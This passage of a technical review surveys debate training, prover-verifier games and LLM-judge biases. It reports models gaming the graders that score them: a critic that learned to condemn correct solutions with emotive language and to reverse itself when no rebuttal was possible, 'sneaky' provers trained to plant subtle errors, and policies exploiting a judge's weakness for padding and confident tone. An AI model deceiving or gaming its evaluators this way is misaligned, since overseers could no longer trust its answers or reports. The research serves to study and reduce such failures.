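Several alternatives did not help. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the policy hacked the judge faster than in ordinary RLAIF. Requiring solutions in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and worsened the decline that followed. Preliminary debates that allowed draws or used a frozen critic did no better than RLAIF.

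The result with a frozen critic is expected, since the critic is in effect a fixed reward whose gaps the generator can learn to exploit. But it seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments, in which a prompted critic helped and selecting for better critiques added no measurable improvement. Best-of-N selection may apply too little pressure for the generator to find a fixed critic's weaknesses. Arcadia Alignment suggests that improving the critic may matter only once the generator has begun to exploit the prompted one.

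Arcadia Alignment's critics also wrote without reasoning privately first. They often raised several false objections before a real one, and by then the judge distrusted them. Critics that can reason first might benefit more from training. Neither experiment establishes how much benefit comes from training the critic, because one was small and the other's runs with a frozen critic were preliminary.

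### A similar experiment in which the critic hacked the judge

A concurrent experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, found that debate training made solutions more accurate while the judge became less reliable. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, and the judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. One version of the debate had a solution and then a critique, and a longer version added a rebuttal and then a final statement by the critic.

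With the Llama judge, both versions produced more accurate solutions than training without a critic, but less accurate ones than RLVR. But in the longer version, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, often for not being a complete proof. Sometimes it agreed with the solution in its first critique, then declared it wrong in its final statement, when the generator could no longer reply. A stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, also rejected correct solutions increasingly often, but the rise was slower. These results come from one run of each version.

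Accuracy can rise while this happens because training depends on differences in reward. In the third row of the invented MCC example, the judge rejects most right answers, but they still earn 0.3 on average and wrong answers earn nothing. Training therefore still favors right answers. It would stop favoring them only if the critic became so persuasive that right and wrong answers earned the same reward.

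The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain why the judge held up in one and not in the other:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Concurrent experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for the starting policy | About a third of answers wrong | Most answers already right |
| Private reasoning | Full reasoning | At most 768 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write |
| Length of critique | At most 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens, or roughly 500 words |
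| Last word | Critic, or generator if there is a rebuttal | Critic |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the first difference. If nine solutions in ten are correct, a critic can win honestly on only one problem in ten, and can do better only by making the judge reject correct solutions. Solutions to harder problems contain more real errors for the critic to find. Limited reasoning also encourages the critic to mislead the judge, because it makes real errors harder to find without making it harder to bluff.

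Giving the critic the last word cannot explain the difference alone, since the critic also spoke last in the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues. It probably made the results worse in the longer version of the concurrent experiment, where the critic could wait until after the rebuttal to attack. The judge's strength also matters, as critics bluffed under the weakened Gemini judge, but the decline with the stronger Qwen judge suggests that judge strength is not the only cause.

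Of these features, critique length has the strongest evidence. Kenton and colleagues found that the critic dominated in their early runs without a length limit, and that the game became stable once they added one. However, no one has yet varied all these features one at a time in the same set-up. The findings of the two experiments also partly agree. In both, the critic learned to object to correct solutions, and the main difference was how often the judge accepted those objections.

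### Checking the critic's objection

*RLAC* (2025) trains a generator and a critic, and uses an external validator to check the critic's objections so that the critic gains nothing from false ones. For a biography, the critic names one fact that it thinks is wrong, and the validator, a program, checks it against Wikipedia. For code, the critic proposes a test and the validator runs it. If the objection holds, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

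This works because an answer is fully correct only if it passes every relevant check, which amounts to passing the check it is most likely to fail. The critic looks for that check, so the others don't need to be run. On eight-sentence biographies, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with *RLAC* got 88.9 per cent of its facts right. Checking every fact during training gave 86.7 per cent and needed 5.7 times as many checks. The *RLAC* model stated slightly fewer correct facts per biography (24.3 compared with 25.1), but also fewer wrong ones (3.0 compared with 3.8).

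Critics that kept learning worked better than fixed ones, which agrees with the preliminary result on frozen critics in debate. But the method needs a reliable way to check each objection, and the tasks that debate is meant for don't have one.

### An attempt at prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator to play prover-estimator debate on QuALITY questions. Both started from the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model but had separate weights. Larger models judged the final subclaims by majority vote.

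The estimator's penalty for each subclaim was the Brier score, (y − p)², where p is the probability it gave and y is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. A probability of 0.5 therefore always gives a penalty of 0.25. The estimator trained after every batch of debates. The prover trained after every fifth batch and was rewarded for exposing badly estimated probabilities and for reaching correct answers.

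Neither role learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent, and in a published transcript from a larger model its probabilities were all close to 0.5. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the starting model stayed almost flat, so its behaviour had hardly changed. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the 8-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 rounds.

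Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that insufficient scale is not the only cause. Their results fit that explanation but also a simpler one, that the models were too weak to divide a claim sensibly or estimate whether its parts were true. According to the abstract, players exploited the estimator's weaknesses, but a prover that barely changed during training cannot have learned to exploit them much.

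The set-up also departed from the theory by training the estimator to give accurate probabilities, whereas in the theoretical game its reward is the negative of the prover's. The debates were too shallow to test obfuscated arguments, and the researchers did not measure obfuscation. The experiment does illustrate that a promising equilibrium helps little if the reward is too noisy to lead training towards it. Even in theory, an honest prover's guaranteed advantage is small, and incoherent subclaims or unreliable final verdicts can easily hide it.

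Guan and Hou propose training in stages. A developer would first make the final verdicts reliable and collect sensible subclaims, then train the estimator on those subclaims alone, and only then train both players together.

### Whether debate made the policy more varied

These experiments measured accuracy, win rates and the quality of verdicts. Their reported results don't include how many different solutions a trained debater gives to the same problem, and neither do the appendices by Kenton and colleagues. The contest problems have a single final answer, so any variety would have to be in the method, which neither the judge nor the answer key rewarded.

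The closest evidence comes from matches in which Kenton and colleagues paired each saved version of the generator with slightly earlier and later versions of the critic, and vice versa. Early in training, later versions usually did better against the same opponent. After about 40 per cent of training, neither player showed consistent improvement, and there were no clear rock-paper-scissors cycles. Play seems to have roughly settled, but the matches do not show whether it settled on one way of arguing or on a mixture.

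The critics' behaviour suggests convergence, since two different prompts led to the same style of criticism. The critics mainly pointed out steps that the solution had skipped or not justified, and quibbled over the wording of the problem. This is a qualitative description of transcripts, and the researchers did not compare it with the range of critiques that the untrained policy would write.

A direct test would compare debate with RLAIF at equal accuracy, counting the distinct correct methods among many solutions to each problem before and after training. D'Aliberti and colleagues counted methods this way for RLVR.

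## Prover-verifier games

In most of the debate experiments, the judge was not trained while the debaters learned to persuade it. A prover-verifier game also trains the judge, called the verifier, on solutions that another model wrote to fool it.

### Complete and sound verifiers

Prover-verifier games come from complexity theory, where an interactive proof is an exchange in which a weak but trusted verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover to decide whether a statement is true. The verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it of a true statement, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound.

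In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), Anil, Zhang and colleagues trained small neural networks to find such a verifier. In one task, a 10 × 10 image of red and blue squares contains a single plus sign, and the verifier must determine whether the plus is blue. It can process only part of the image, so the prover chooses which part. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, and the prover is rewarded when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. When the plus is blue, the prover does best by pointing to it. When the plus is red, the prover points to the patch most likely to pass for a blue plus, and a good verifier checks that patch and answers "no".

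### Why the verifier has to move first

The outcome depends on the order in which the prover and verifier choose their whole strategies, which for neural networks means their weights. The order also includes when the players learn which problem they face, so there are eight possible orders. Anil and colleagues show that only two of these orders guarantee that every equilibrium is a complete and sound protocol.

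| Order | What can go wrong at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| The verifier commits first, before the problem appears (two orders) | Nothing |
| Both commit at once, before the problem appears | The verifier ignores the prover, and neither gains by changing alone |
| The prover commits first, then the verifier, then the problem appears | The prover sends useless messages |
| The problem appears before the verifier commits (four orders) | The verifier adopts the rule "always give this answer" and checks nothing |

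A prover that moves first sends useless messages because informative ones would raise its average penalty. Suppose that half the images contain a blue plus, and that the prover's penalty is −log p, where p is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". If the messages reveal nothing, the verifier's best choice is p = 0.5 for every image, and the penalty is always 0.69. If the messages let the verifier be 99 per cent sure of the right answer, the penalty is 0.01 when the plus is blue and 4.61 when it is red, an average of 2.31.

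A verifier that moves first has to choose a rule that accounts for the prover's best attempt to exploit it. Accepting every message would let the prover fool it on every red image, while ignoring the messages would give up its only help. Its best choice is to look where the prover points and check the colour. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, like the one in prover-estimator debate, but with the verifier as the leader.

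Working out how a follower will respond takes a lot of compute, so Anil and colleagues used ordinary alternating updates and then tested whether the resulting verifier could withstand a stronger prover. They froze the verifier and either trained the prover further or optimised the messages directly. At least 99 per cent of the verifier's "yes" answers were still right. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover gave no correct "yes" answers in the same test.

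High accuracy during training would not have been enough evidence, because the verifier might have learned to rely on an irrelevant feature of the prover's messages that happened to correlate with the right answer.

### The theorem for worked solutions

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game from yes-or-no questions to maths problems, where the prover has to find the answer as well as argue for it. They also split the prover's job into a helpful role and a sneaky role. Completeness now means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier gives each solution a score of 1. Soundness means that the verifier gives a score of 0 to every wrong solution from any prover of the same model family.

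Their theorem covers any reward rule that meets two conditions. A solution that fits the prover's role must always earn more than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, one with a higher verifier score must earn more. Under such a rule, the players are at a verifier-led equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold.

Suppose both properties hold. The helpful role already gets the highest possible reward. The sneaky role scores 0 for any wrong solution and would earn even less for a right one. The verifier makes no mistakes, so no player can gain by changing strategy. Now suppose the players are at an equilibrium. The verifier's loss must be zero, because a perfect verifier was available. If a wrong solution could score above 0, the sneaky role would gain by switching to it, which contradicts the equilibrium. A similar argument shows that the helpful role must be correct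 and convincing on every problem.

Real training meets few of the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that the prover can give any solution to any problem, so the sneaky role always finds any weakness in the verifier. It also assumes that the available verifiers include a perfect one, although the game is designed for a weak verifier. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models do not match the theory exactly, because they sample their answers randomly and can represent only some strategies.

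Here, "correct" means only that the final number matches the answer key. A solution that reaches 48 km/h through two errors that cancel out counts as correct, and a sound verifier may accept it.

### One round of training

The researchers trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems, to which they added 100,000 synthetic ones. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. They split the problems in half so that the prover and verifier never trained on the same one.

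Each round starts with the verifier. It sees pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, and learns to score the right one higher. For each pair, the loss is

−log σ(V(right) − V(wrong)),

where V is the verifier's score, which can be any number. The loss is 0.13 if the right solution scores 2 points higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the wrong one scores 2 points higher. A small extra penalty keeps the scores centred on zero.

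In the first round, the wrong solutions are the starting model's ordinary mistakes. Later rounds replace some of them with solutions drawn equally from the provers of all earlier rounds.

The researchers then freeze the verifier and train the prover with reinforcement learning. A prompt assigns the prover the helpful or the sneaky role with equal probability. In the main experiment, they stop training when the sneaky role's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful role's right ones. The next round restarts both models from their original weights, so only the verifier's training data changes between rounds.

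Training the verifier on all the earlier provers serves the same purpose as averaging over earlier versions in rock-paper-scissors, since a verifier trained only against the latest trick might fall for an older one again. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), explains that an exploit stops working once it is in the verifier's data, so the sneaky role has to find a different one in every round. That would make the exploits vary from round to round, but it gives no single prover an incentive to use several. The researchers did not count how many distinct exploits appeared.

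### Scoring four solutions under two reward rules

The rule that worked best is signed relative convincingness (SRC). The researchers take several solutions written in the same role for the same problem and subtract their average score from each one's score V, which gives V′. The reward is then

- V′ if V′ is positive and the solution fits the role,
- −V′ if V′ is positive and the solution does not fit the role,
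- −1 if V′ is zero or negative.

Correctness-gated convincingness (CGC) is simpler. The reward is V if the solution fits the role and −2 otherwise.

The table uses four invented solutions to the average-speed problem, with verifier scores that average 0.2. It shows the same four for each role, as if that role had written them, so that the roles can be compared.

| Solution | V | V′ | SRC, helpful | SRC, sneaky | CGC, helpful | CGC, sneaky |
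|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 km/h, clear steps | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | −1.4 | 1.6 | −2 |
| 48 km/h, hard to follow | −0.4 | −0.6 | −1 | −1 | −0.4 | −2 |
| 50 km/h, fluent | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −2 | 0.8 |
| 50 km/h, clumsy | −1.2 | −1.4 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.2 |

In the helpful role, the two rules have opposite effects on the second solution, which is correct but unconvincing. Its CGC reward is above the average of −0.7, so training makes it more likely. Its SRC reward is below the average of −0.3 and below that of the fluent wrong solution. SRC therefore breaks the theorem's first condition, that a solution fitting the role must always earn more than one that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues chose to put convincingness first because it helped training converge.

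In the sneaky role, CGC and SRC treat an unconvincing wrong solution differently. Under CGC, a starting model that usually gives right answers earns close to −2 on average, so even an unconvincing wrong solution, at −1.2, is an improvement. The model therefore gains reward fastest by first learning to be wrong in whatever way is easiest, and learning to be convincing later. SRC gives an unconvincing wrong solution −1, the same as an unconvincing right one, so the model gains nothing from being wrong until it is also more convincing than average.

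### Effects on people and on the verifier

When a prover was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions became hard to read. They grew longer as the prover solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. OpenAI reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less heavily optimised ones.

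The main human test used 75 people, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. Excluding four participants who did no better than chance left 15,983 judgements. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and faster as the training rounds went on. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the starting model's, and more of them were correct. This is the experiment's most important result, because the prover had trained only against a small model.

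The test covered only problems for which a prover gave both right and wrong answers, which excluded about a third of the problems in each round. The subject was also easy. It is unknown whether the benefit extends to solutions that people could not check even with plenty of time.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds. In an example from OpenAI, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover worked out Shawna's age correctly but then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third round, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and the father's as 75. Both multiplications are correct, but the prover misrepresented the problem by making Shawna five times as old as Aliya. People also got worse at judging sneaky solutions over the rounds, but this finding comes from a flawed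 pilot study. Its ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifier by training new provers solely to fool it and counting how many training steps this took. The number rose over five rounds. After the first round, a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size withstood every attack for the full 8,000 training steps. One a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until the last round. Kirchner and colleagues do not claim that the verifiers can resist every possible prover.

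The training worked for verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size. With a verifier a tenth the size of the smallest of these, training became unstable, and one solution was full of phrases about "useful notations" and gave people's ages in dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, but they say better-chosen training settings might have helped at both extremes. Debate also worked best with a moderate gap in ability.

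They also tried a version without roles, in which the prover's only reward was the verifier's score. The verifier still learned from the prover's right and wrong solutions and became harder to fool with the same kind of attack, but it did not always become more robust to other attacks. The flawed pilot study found no significant change in how well people judged these solutions. Opposed roles may therefore matter more for legibility than for making a verifier resist one kind of attack, but the comparison is too weak to settle this.

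### When the two roles develop different styles

Under CGC, the sneaky role needed fewer steps to fool the verifier in the third round than in the first, and the number began to rise only from the fifth. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly settled into different styles and that the verifier learned to recognise those styles.

The verifier's training data can let it score well without checking any maths. If the helpful role is right 95 per cent of the time and the sneaky role is wrong 95 per cent of the time, a verifier that only recognises which role wrote a solution is right 95 per cent of the time. But it will accept a wrong solution written in the helpful role's style, so the sneaky role can succeed by copying that style. This difference in style is the "tell" that Anil and colleagues warned about.

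The researchers trained a very small classifier to guess which role had written each solution. They measured how often it ranked a random solution from one role above a random solution from the other, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Under SRC, this figure came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. Under CGC, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout training.

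If the explanation is right, opposed rewards made the outputs more varied, and this harmed the grader. Measuring variety across the two roles' pooled solutions would have shown an increase. But the variety was in surface style, and the verifier could judge solutions by that style more easily than by checking the answer.

The evidence is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it. Overlapping styles could also result from a good verifier, because the sneaky role has to imitate sound solutions closely once the verifier checks the maths. The researchers tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for SRC and reused it for CGC, and they note that CGC may need better settings or more rounds. They did not test the CGC solutions on people.

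A developer could weaken the link by giving the verifier more of the helpful role's mistakes and more of the sneaky role's right answers. But both become rare as training succeeds, so these examples would be hardest to find late in training, when they would be most needed.

### Verifiers that ask questions

In these games, the prover sends one message and the verifier scores it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2025) lets the verifier ask questions. In theory, exchanging many messages instead of one expands the problems the verifier can settle from NP to PSPACE, the class that ideal debate reaches with two opponents. Using two provers that cannot communicate with each other expands this further, because the verifier can question them separately and compare their answers.

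The theorem of Anil and colleagues restricts the strategies each player can use. When Hammond and Adam-Day relaxed these restrictions, they found a case in which reaching the verifier-led equilibrium was neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system. Their game avoids this problem by judging the verifier on its worst case instead of its average. A verifier that one program in a thousand can fool has a high average score, but an adversary would submit that program every time.

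In their experiment with language models, the verifier had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. They fine-tuned both models on earlier conversations over eight rounds. Letting the verifier question one or two provers raised its accuracy by about 11 per cent compared with a verifier trained alone.

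Part of that gain may reflect a badly trained baseline. The method trained only on conversations in which the verifier reached the right verdict. The lone verifier rarely accepted a program at the start, so most of its right verdicts were rejections, and training on them made it accept even fewer. *Neural Interactive Proofs* calls this mode collapse, although the verifier's verdicts became less varied, not the answers. The researchers corrected it by replacing the verifier's guess with the true label in some conversations. The lone verifier then became much more accurate on average, while the interactive methods' accuracy changed little, so the advantage of interaction must have shrunk.

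The correction also made every method less likely to fail on the same program every time, and debate did particularly well on this measure. The experiments did not use the worst-case training methods that the theory describes.

Other researchers have tried such exchanges without training. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to graduate-level science questions before the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The verifier accepted 12 of the 198 answers. When the prover was told that its verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, the verifier accepted 18. These provers were only prompted, so the results are weak evidence about how a prover trained against that verifier would perform. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a verifier's verdicts fell to near chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard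 expert questions, because the verifier lacked the knowledge to follow up on the prover's claims.

### The price of legibility

The helpful prover in the OpenAI experiment solved fewer problems than a prover trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the figures at about 60 and 80 per cent respectively. OpenAI says the helpful prover improved half as much as a prover trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the "legibility tax".

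"Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" suggests that the accuracy lost in legibility training may come from making the prover work out the answer and explain it in the same solution, which kept it from exploring freely without confusing the verifier. The helpful and sneaky roles also shared one set of weights, and the helpful role's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the model was learning to give wrong answers in the sneaky role at the same time.

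Kim and Lee first train a solver only to get right answers, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work for a verifier. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it is given the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The solver and translator both started from Llama 2 7B, and the verifier from the smaller Qwen2-1.5B.

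| Model | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept nearly all of the solver's accuracy, but this was almost guaranteed because the prompt gave it the solver's final answer to copy, which it did 99.8 per cent of the time. It is harder to show that the rewritten solutions are easier to check, and Kim and Lee did not test this on people.

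In the published example, a librarian lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator writes that the first day's figure is 42 and the second day's is 126, then answers 168. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps and answers 126. The faithful version is shorter than before, but it leaves out the addition, the one step that would show a reader which answer is right.

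Decoupling also means that the faithful translator must present a wrong answer whenever the solver is wrong, which happens on 43 per cent of the test problems. The helpful role in the ordinary game doesn't have to defend mistakes. Kim and Lee note in their proof that in these cases both translators are trying to trick the verifier. Their practical reward rule reduces the incentive to do so but doesn't remove it. When the solver is wrong, a translation that is more convincing than average earns −V′, where V′ is its scaled score, while one below average earns −2. Kim and Lee compare four translations at a time and scale the scores to unit variance, so V′ can't exceed about 1.7, and an above-average translation of a wrong answer always earns more than a below-average one.

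The 22.3 per cent for the ordinary game comes from Kim and Lee's small reproduction, which closed about a quarter of the gap between the starting model and the solver, while OpenAI's experiment closed half. Kim and Lee gave the sneaky role the correct answer, used a different training algorithm and stopped in the fourth round, when the sneaky role could no longer match the helpful role's scores. They suggest the tax may also have arisen because the prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. Current reasoning models have that room, so a separate translator might not be needed to remove much of the tax.

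Studies of ordinary training suggest that the loss of legibility varies. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested how often weak models could finish a problem when given the first part of a stronger model's reasoning. Across twelve open models, the more accurate ones tended to be slightly less helpful (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120B, ranked eleventh for helpfulness, but Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the next most accurate, ranked first, so accuracy and legibility can go together. The test measures whether weak models can continue an argument, which is a different skill from spotting an error in it.

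*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that adding a reward for the quality of the reasoning made it more verifiable without lowering final accuracy. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, report that training on correct answers alone sometimes makes a model's reasoning easier to monitor, depending on the training data. They attribute the improvement mainly to closer attention to the prompt and a narrower distribution of responses. If so, legibility and varied output may sometimes conflict, since reasoning that follows a familiar pattern is easier to check.

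### What later systems kept

Kim and Lee's reproduction is smaller than the original, and later work has mostly borrowed parts of the game instead of repeating it at a larger scale. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) keeps both opposed provers but applies them to image classification. One prover selects features meant to help the verifier, the other selects features meant to mislead it, and the verifier can decline to answer. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) replaces the sneaky role with noise added to the evidence that a model reads. This takes less compute, but random noise isn't chosen to exploit the model's weaknesses.

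*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) applies the cycle of attack and retraining to graders of general answers, for which no answer key exists. An attacker looks for answers that a reward model scores highly but that are unusual according to an uncertainty measure based on two reward models. The researchers assume that such answers are bad, add about a thousand of them to the training data and train a new reward model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. The method needs no labels, but the uncertainty measure may not detect an error that both reward models share, and the attacker would then miss it.

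*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) uses a trained verifier to reward a model for writing mathematical proofs. When the model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The paper therefore also trains the model to assess its own proofs by the verifier's standards. *V1* (2026) warns that when a generator and verifier are trained to cooperate, the generator may start producing empty solutions because they are easy for the verifier to judge.

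### How the game differs from debate

A verifier usually sees one solution at a time, with nobody to point out its flaws, a setup Kirchner and colleagues compare to consultancy. It learns what to reject during training, from the sneaky role's solutions. In debate, a critic points out flaws in the solution the judge is assessing, so it can expose a kind of error the judge has never seen, provided the judge understands the objection. A verifier has to recognise the error itself, but it does not depend on a critic that may mislead it.

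Training the verifier between rounds also lets the developer use the answer key to correct the verifier's mistakes, whereas a frozen judge keeps the same weaknesses for the debaters to find. Without the answer key, the verifier could not learn that a convincing solution with the answer 50 km/h was wrong.

The game requires an answer key, so developers can use it only on problems where RLVR already works. On those problems, it adds readable solutions and a verifier that developers might use on problems without a key. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on varied subjects would make legibility carry over to problems without a key, but they trained on only one dataset and did not test this. For now, developers training on open-ended tasks usually have to rely on an LLM judge.

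## How an LLM judge's errors pass into the model it trains

Developers usually test an LLM judge on a fixed set of answers before using it in training. Training then changes the model's answers and favours those the judge overrates. The judge's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how good its rewards will be later, although such tests do show what kinds of mistakes judges tend to make.

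### Biases on ordinary answers

A biased judge responds to something irrelevant to quality, such as the order in which it reads two answers. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured twelve biases using pairs of answers that people had already ranked. For example, they tested the effect of a confident tone by rewriting the worse answer to sound certain and the better one to sound less certain. The table gives the share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after such a change.

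| Judge | Worse answer made longer | Worse answer made more confident | Worse answer shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 17.7% | 45.8% |
| Prometheus-7B, fine-tuned as a judge | 51.2% | 68.4% | 30.8% |

Some of these reversals are noise, because any rewriting can change a close verdict. Across all twelve tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, a small net loss of 93. Prometheus changed 1,251 from right to wrong and 352 from wrong to right, a net loss of 899.

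Newer judges still differ widely in how much order affects them. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed each pair of answers in both orders to 21 judges, including models released in 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no preference for either position, while Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one position 69 per cent of the time. Qwen 3 8B was also among the most repeatable judges, so asking it the same question again would not have exposed the problem. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found a milder bias in a strong judge, MiniMax-M2.7, which changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when they reversed the order.

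A judge may show no preference for length among ordinary answers and still accept a worse answer once it is padded. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict, below 0.011 for every judge. But when Yang and colleagues padded answers with irrelevant text, their measure of length bias was about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges and 0.55 for the smallest Qwen judge. The weakness to padding matters more in training, because a policy can learn to pad its answers.

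Judges also tend to overlook unjustified confidence. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims. The judges kept the same verdict after 94.5 per cent of the edits that did not change the right answer, but changed it after only 31.9 per cent of the edits that did. They missed edits that made a claim more certain, such as changing "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves", more often than edits that made it cover more cases. A policy could therefore drop its caveats without losing much reward.

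Self-preference is harder to measure, since a model may favour its own answers because they are better, a problem that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that can read both images and text, and found some self-preference in all of them, along with signs of a preference for models from the same family. In RLAIF, the optimiser compares answers from a single policy, so an equal bonus for every answer would cancel out when the advantages are computed. Self-preference would affect training only if it favoured some of the policy's answers over others. Some researchers link self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge. If they are right, a judge that resembles the policy could reward the policy's most typical answers and so narrow its output.

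Developers have standard corrections for some of these biases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts disagree. For length, it suggests telling the judge to penalise padding, or cutting all answers to a fixed length. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a correction for order bias during training. The policy writes 16 answers, and the judge compares each one with the next one in a ring. Every answer appears once in first place and once in second, and the judge makes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed for all pairs. The developers also hid the policy's reasoning from the judge and used an early version of the model to limit drift, even though the judge scored another version higher.

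A correction tuned for one judge may not suit another. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that length bias varies between model families, and *BabelJudge* (2026) found that it varies between languages. In *BabelJudge*, a judge's susceptibility to length rose from 0.075 in English to 0.250 in Hindi. In Swahili, the judge gave the same verdict in both orders of the answers only 48 per cent of the time.

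### When training searches for the judge's mistakes

These corrections deal with known biases, but training can exploit any mistake by the judge that earns reward. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, write four answers to each of a set of grade-school maths problems and judge whether each answer was correct, without an answer key. Training then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. On new problems, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy stayed near 20 per cent.

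The difference between these two rates, the judge-truth gap, depends on how often the policy is right and on the judge's two kinds of error. Let a be the policy's accuracy, FPR the judge's false-positive rate, and FNR its false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a share 1 − FNR of the right answers and a share FPR of the wrong ones, so its overall acceptance rate is

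a × (1 − FNR) + (1 − a) × FPR.

Subtracting a leaves

gap = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR.

In the most conservative of Zhou's three runs, the judge was already poor at rejecting wrong answers, and training made it worse. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.651 to 0.906. The gap grew from 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or 0.51, to 0.798 × 0.906 − 0.202 × 0.035, or 0.72. Larger models started with better judges but ended with similar false-positive rates. With an 8-billion-parameter model as both policy and judge, the rate rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

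The formula also shows that the gap can't exceed 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by making the policy answer in a short fixed format with its reasoning mode off. When the policy was usually right, the gap was small or even negative:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, maths, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 0.791 | 0.735 |
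| 8B model, maths, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 4B model, maths, step-by-step reasoning | 83.6% | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4B model, questions about common misconceptions | 89.3% | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The gap can be small even when the judge is poor at recognising mistakes. In the third row, it is small because there were few wrong answers after training, but the judge still accepted 54 per cent of them. The danger is greatest on problems that the policy usually gets wrong, which are also where developers most want it to improve.

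When Zhou rewarded the model for matching the answer key, with the same algorithm and data, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the gap hardly changed. This suggests that the judge's reward caused the gap to grow. When another model, Gemma 3 12B, played both roles, the result varied more, and only three of five runs showed the same pattern.

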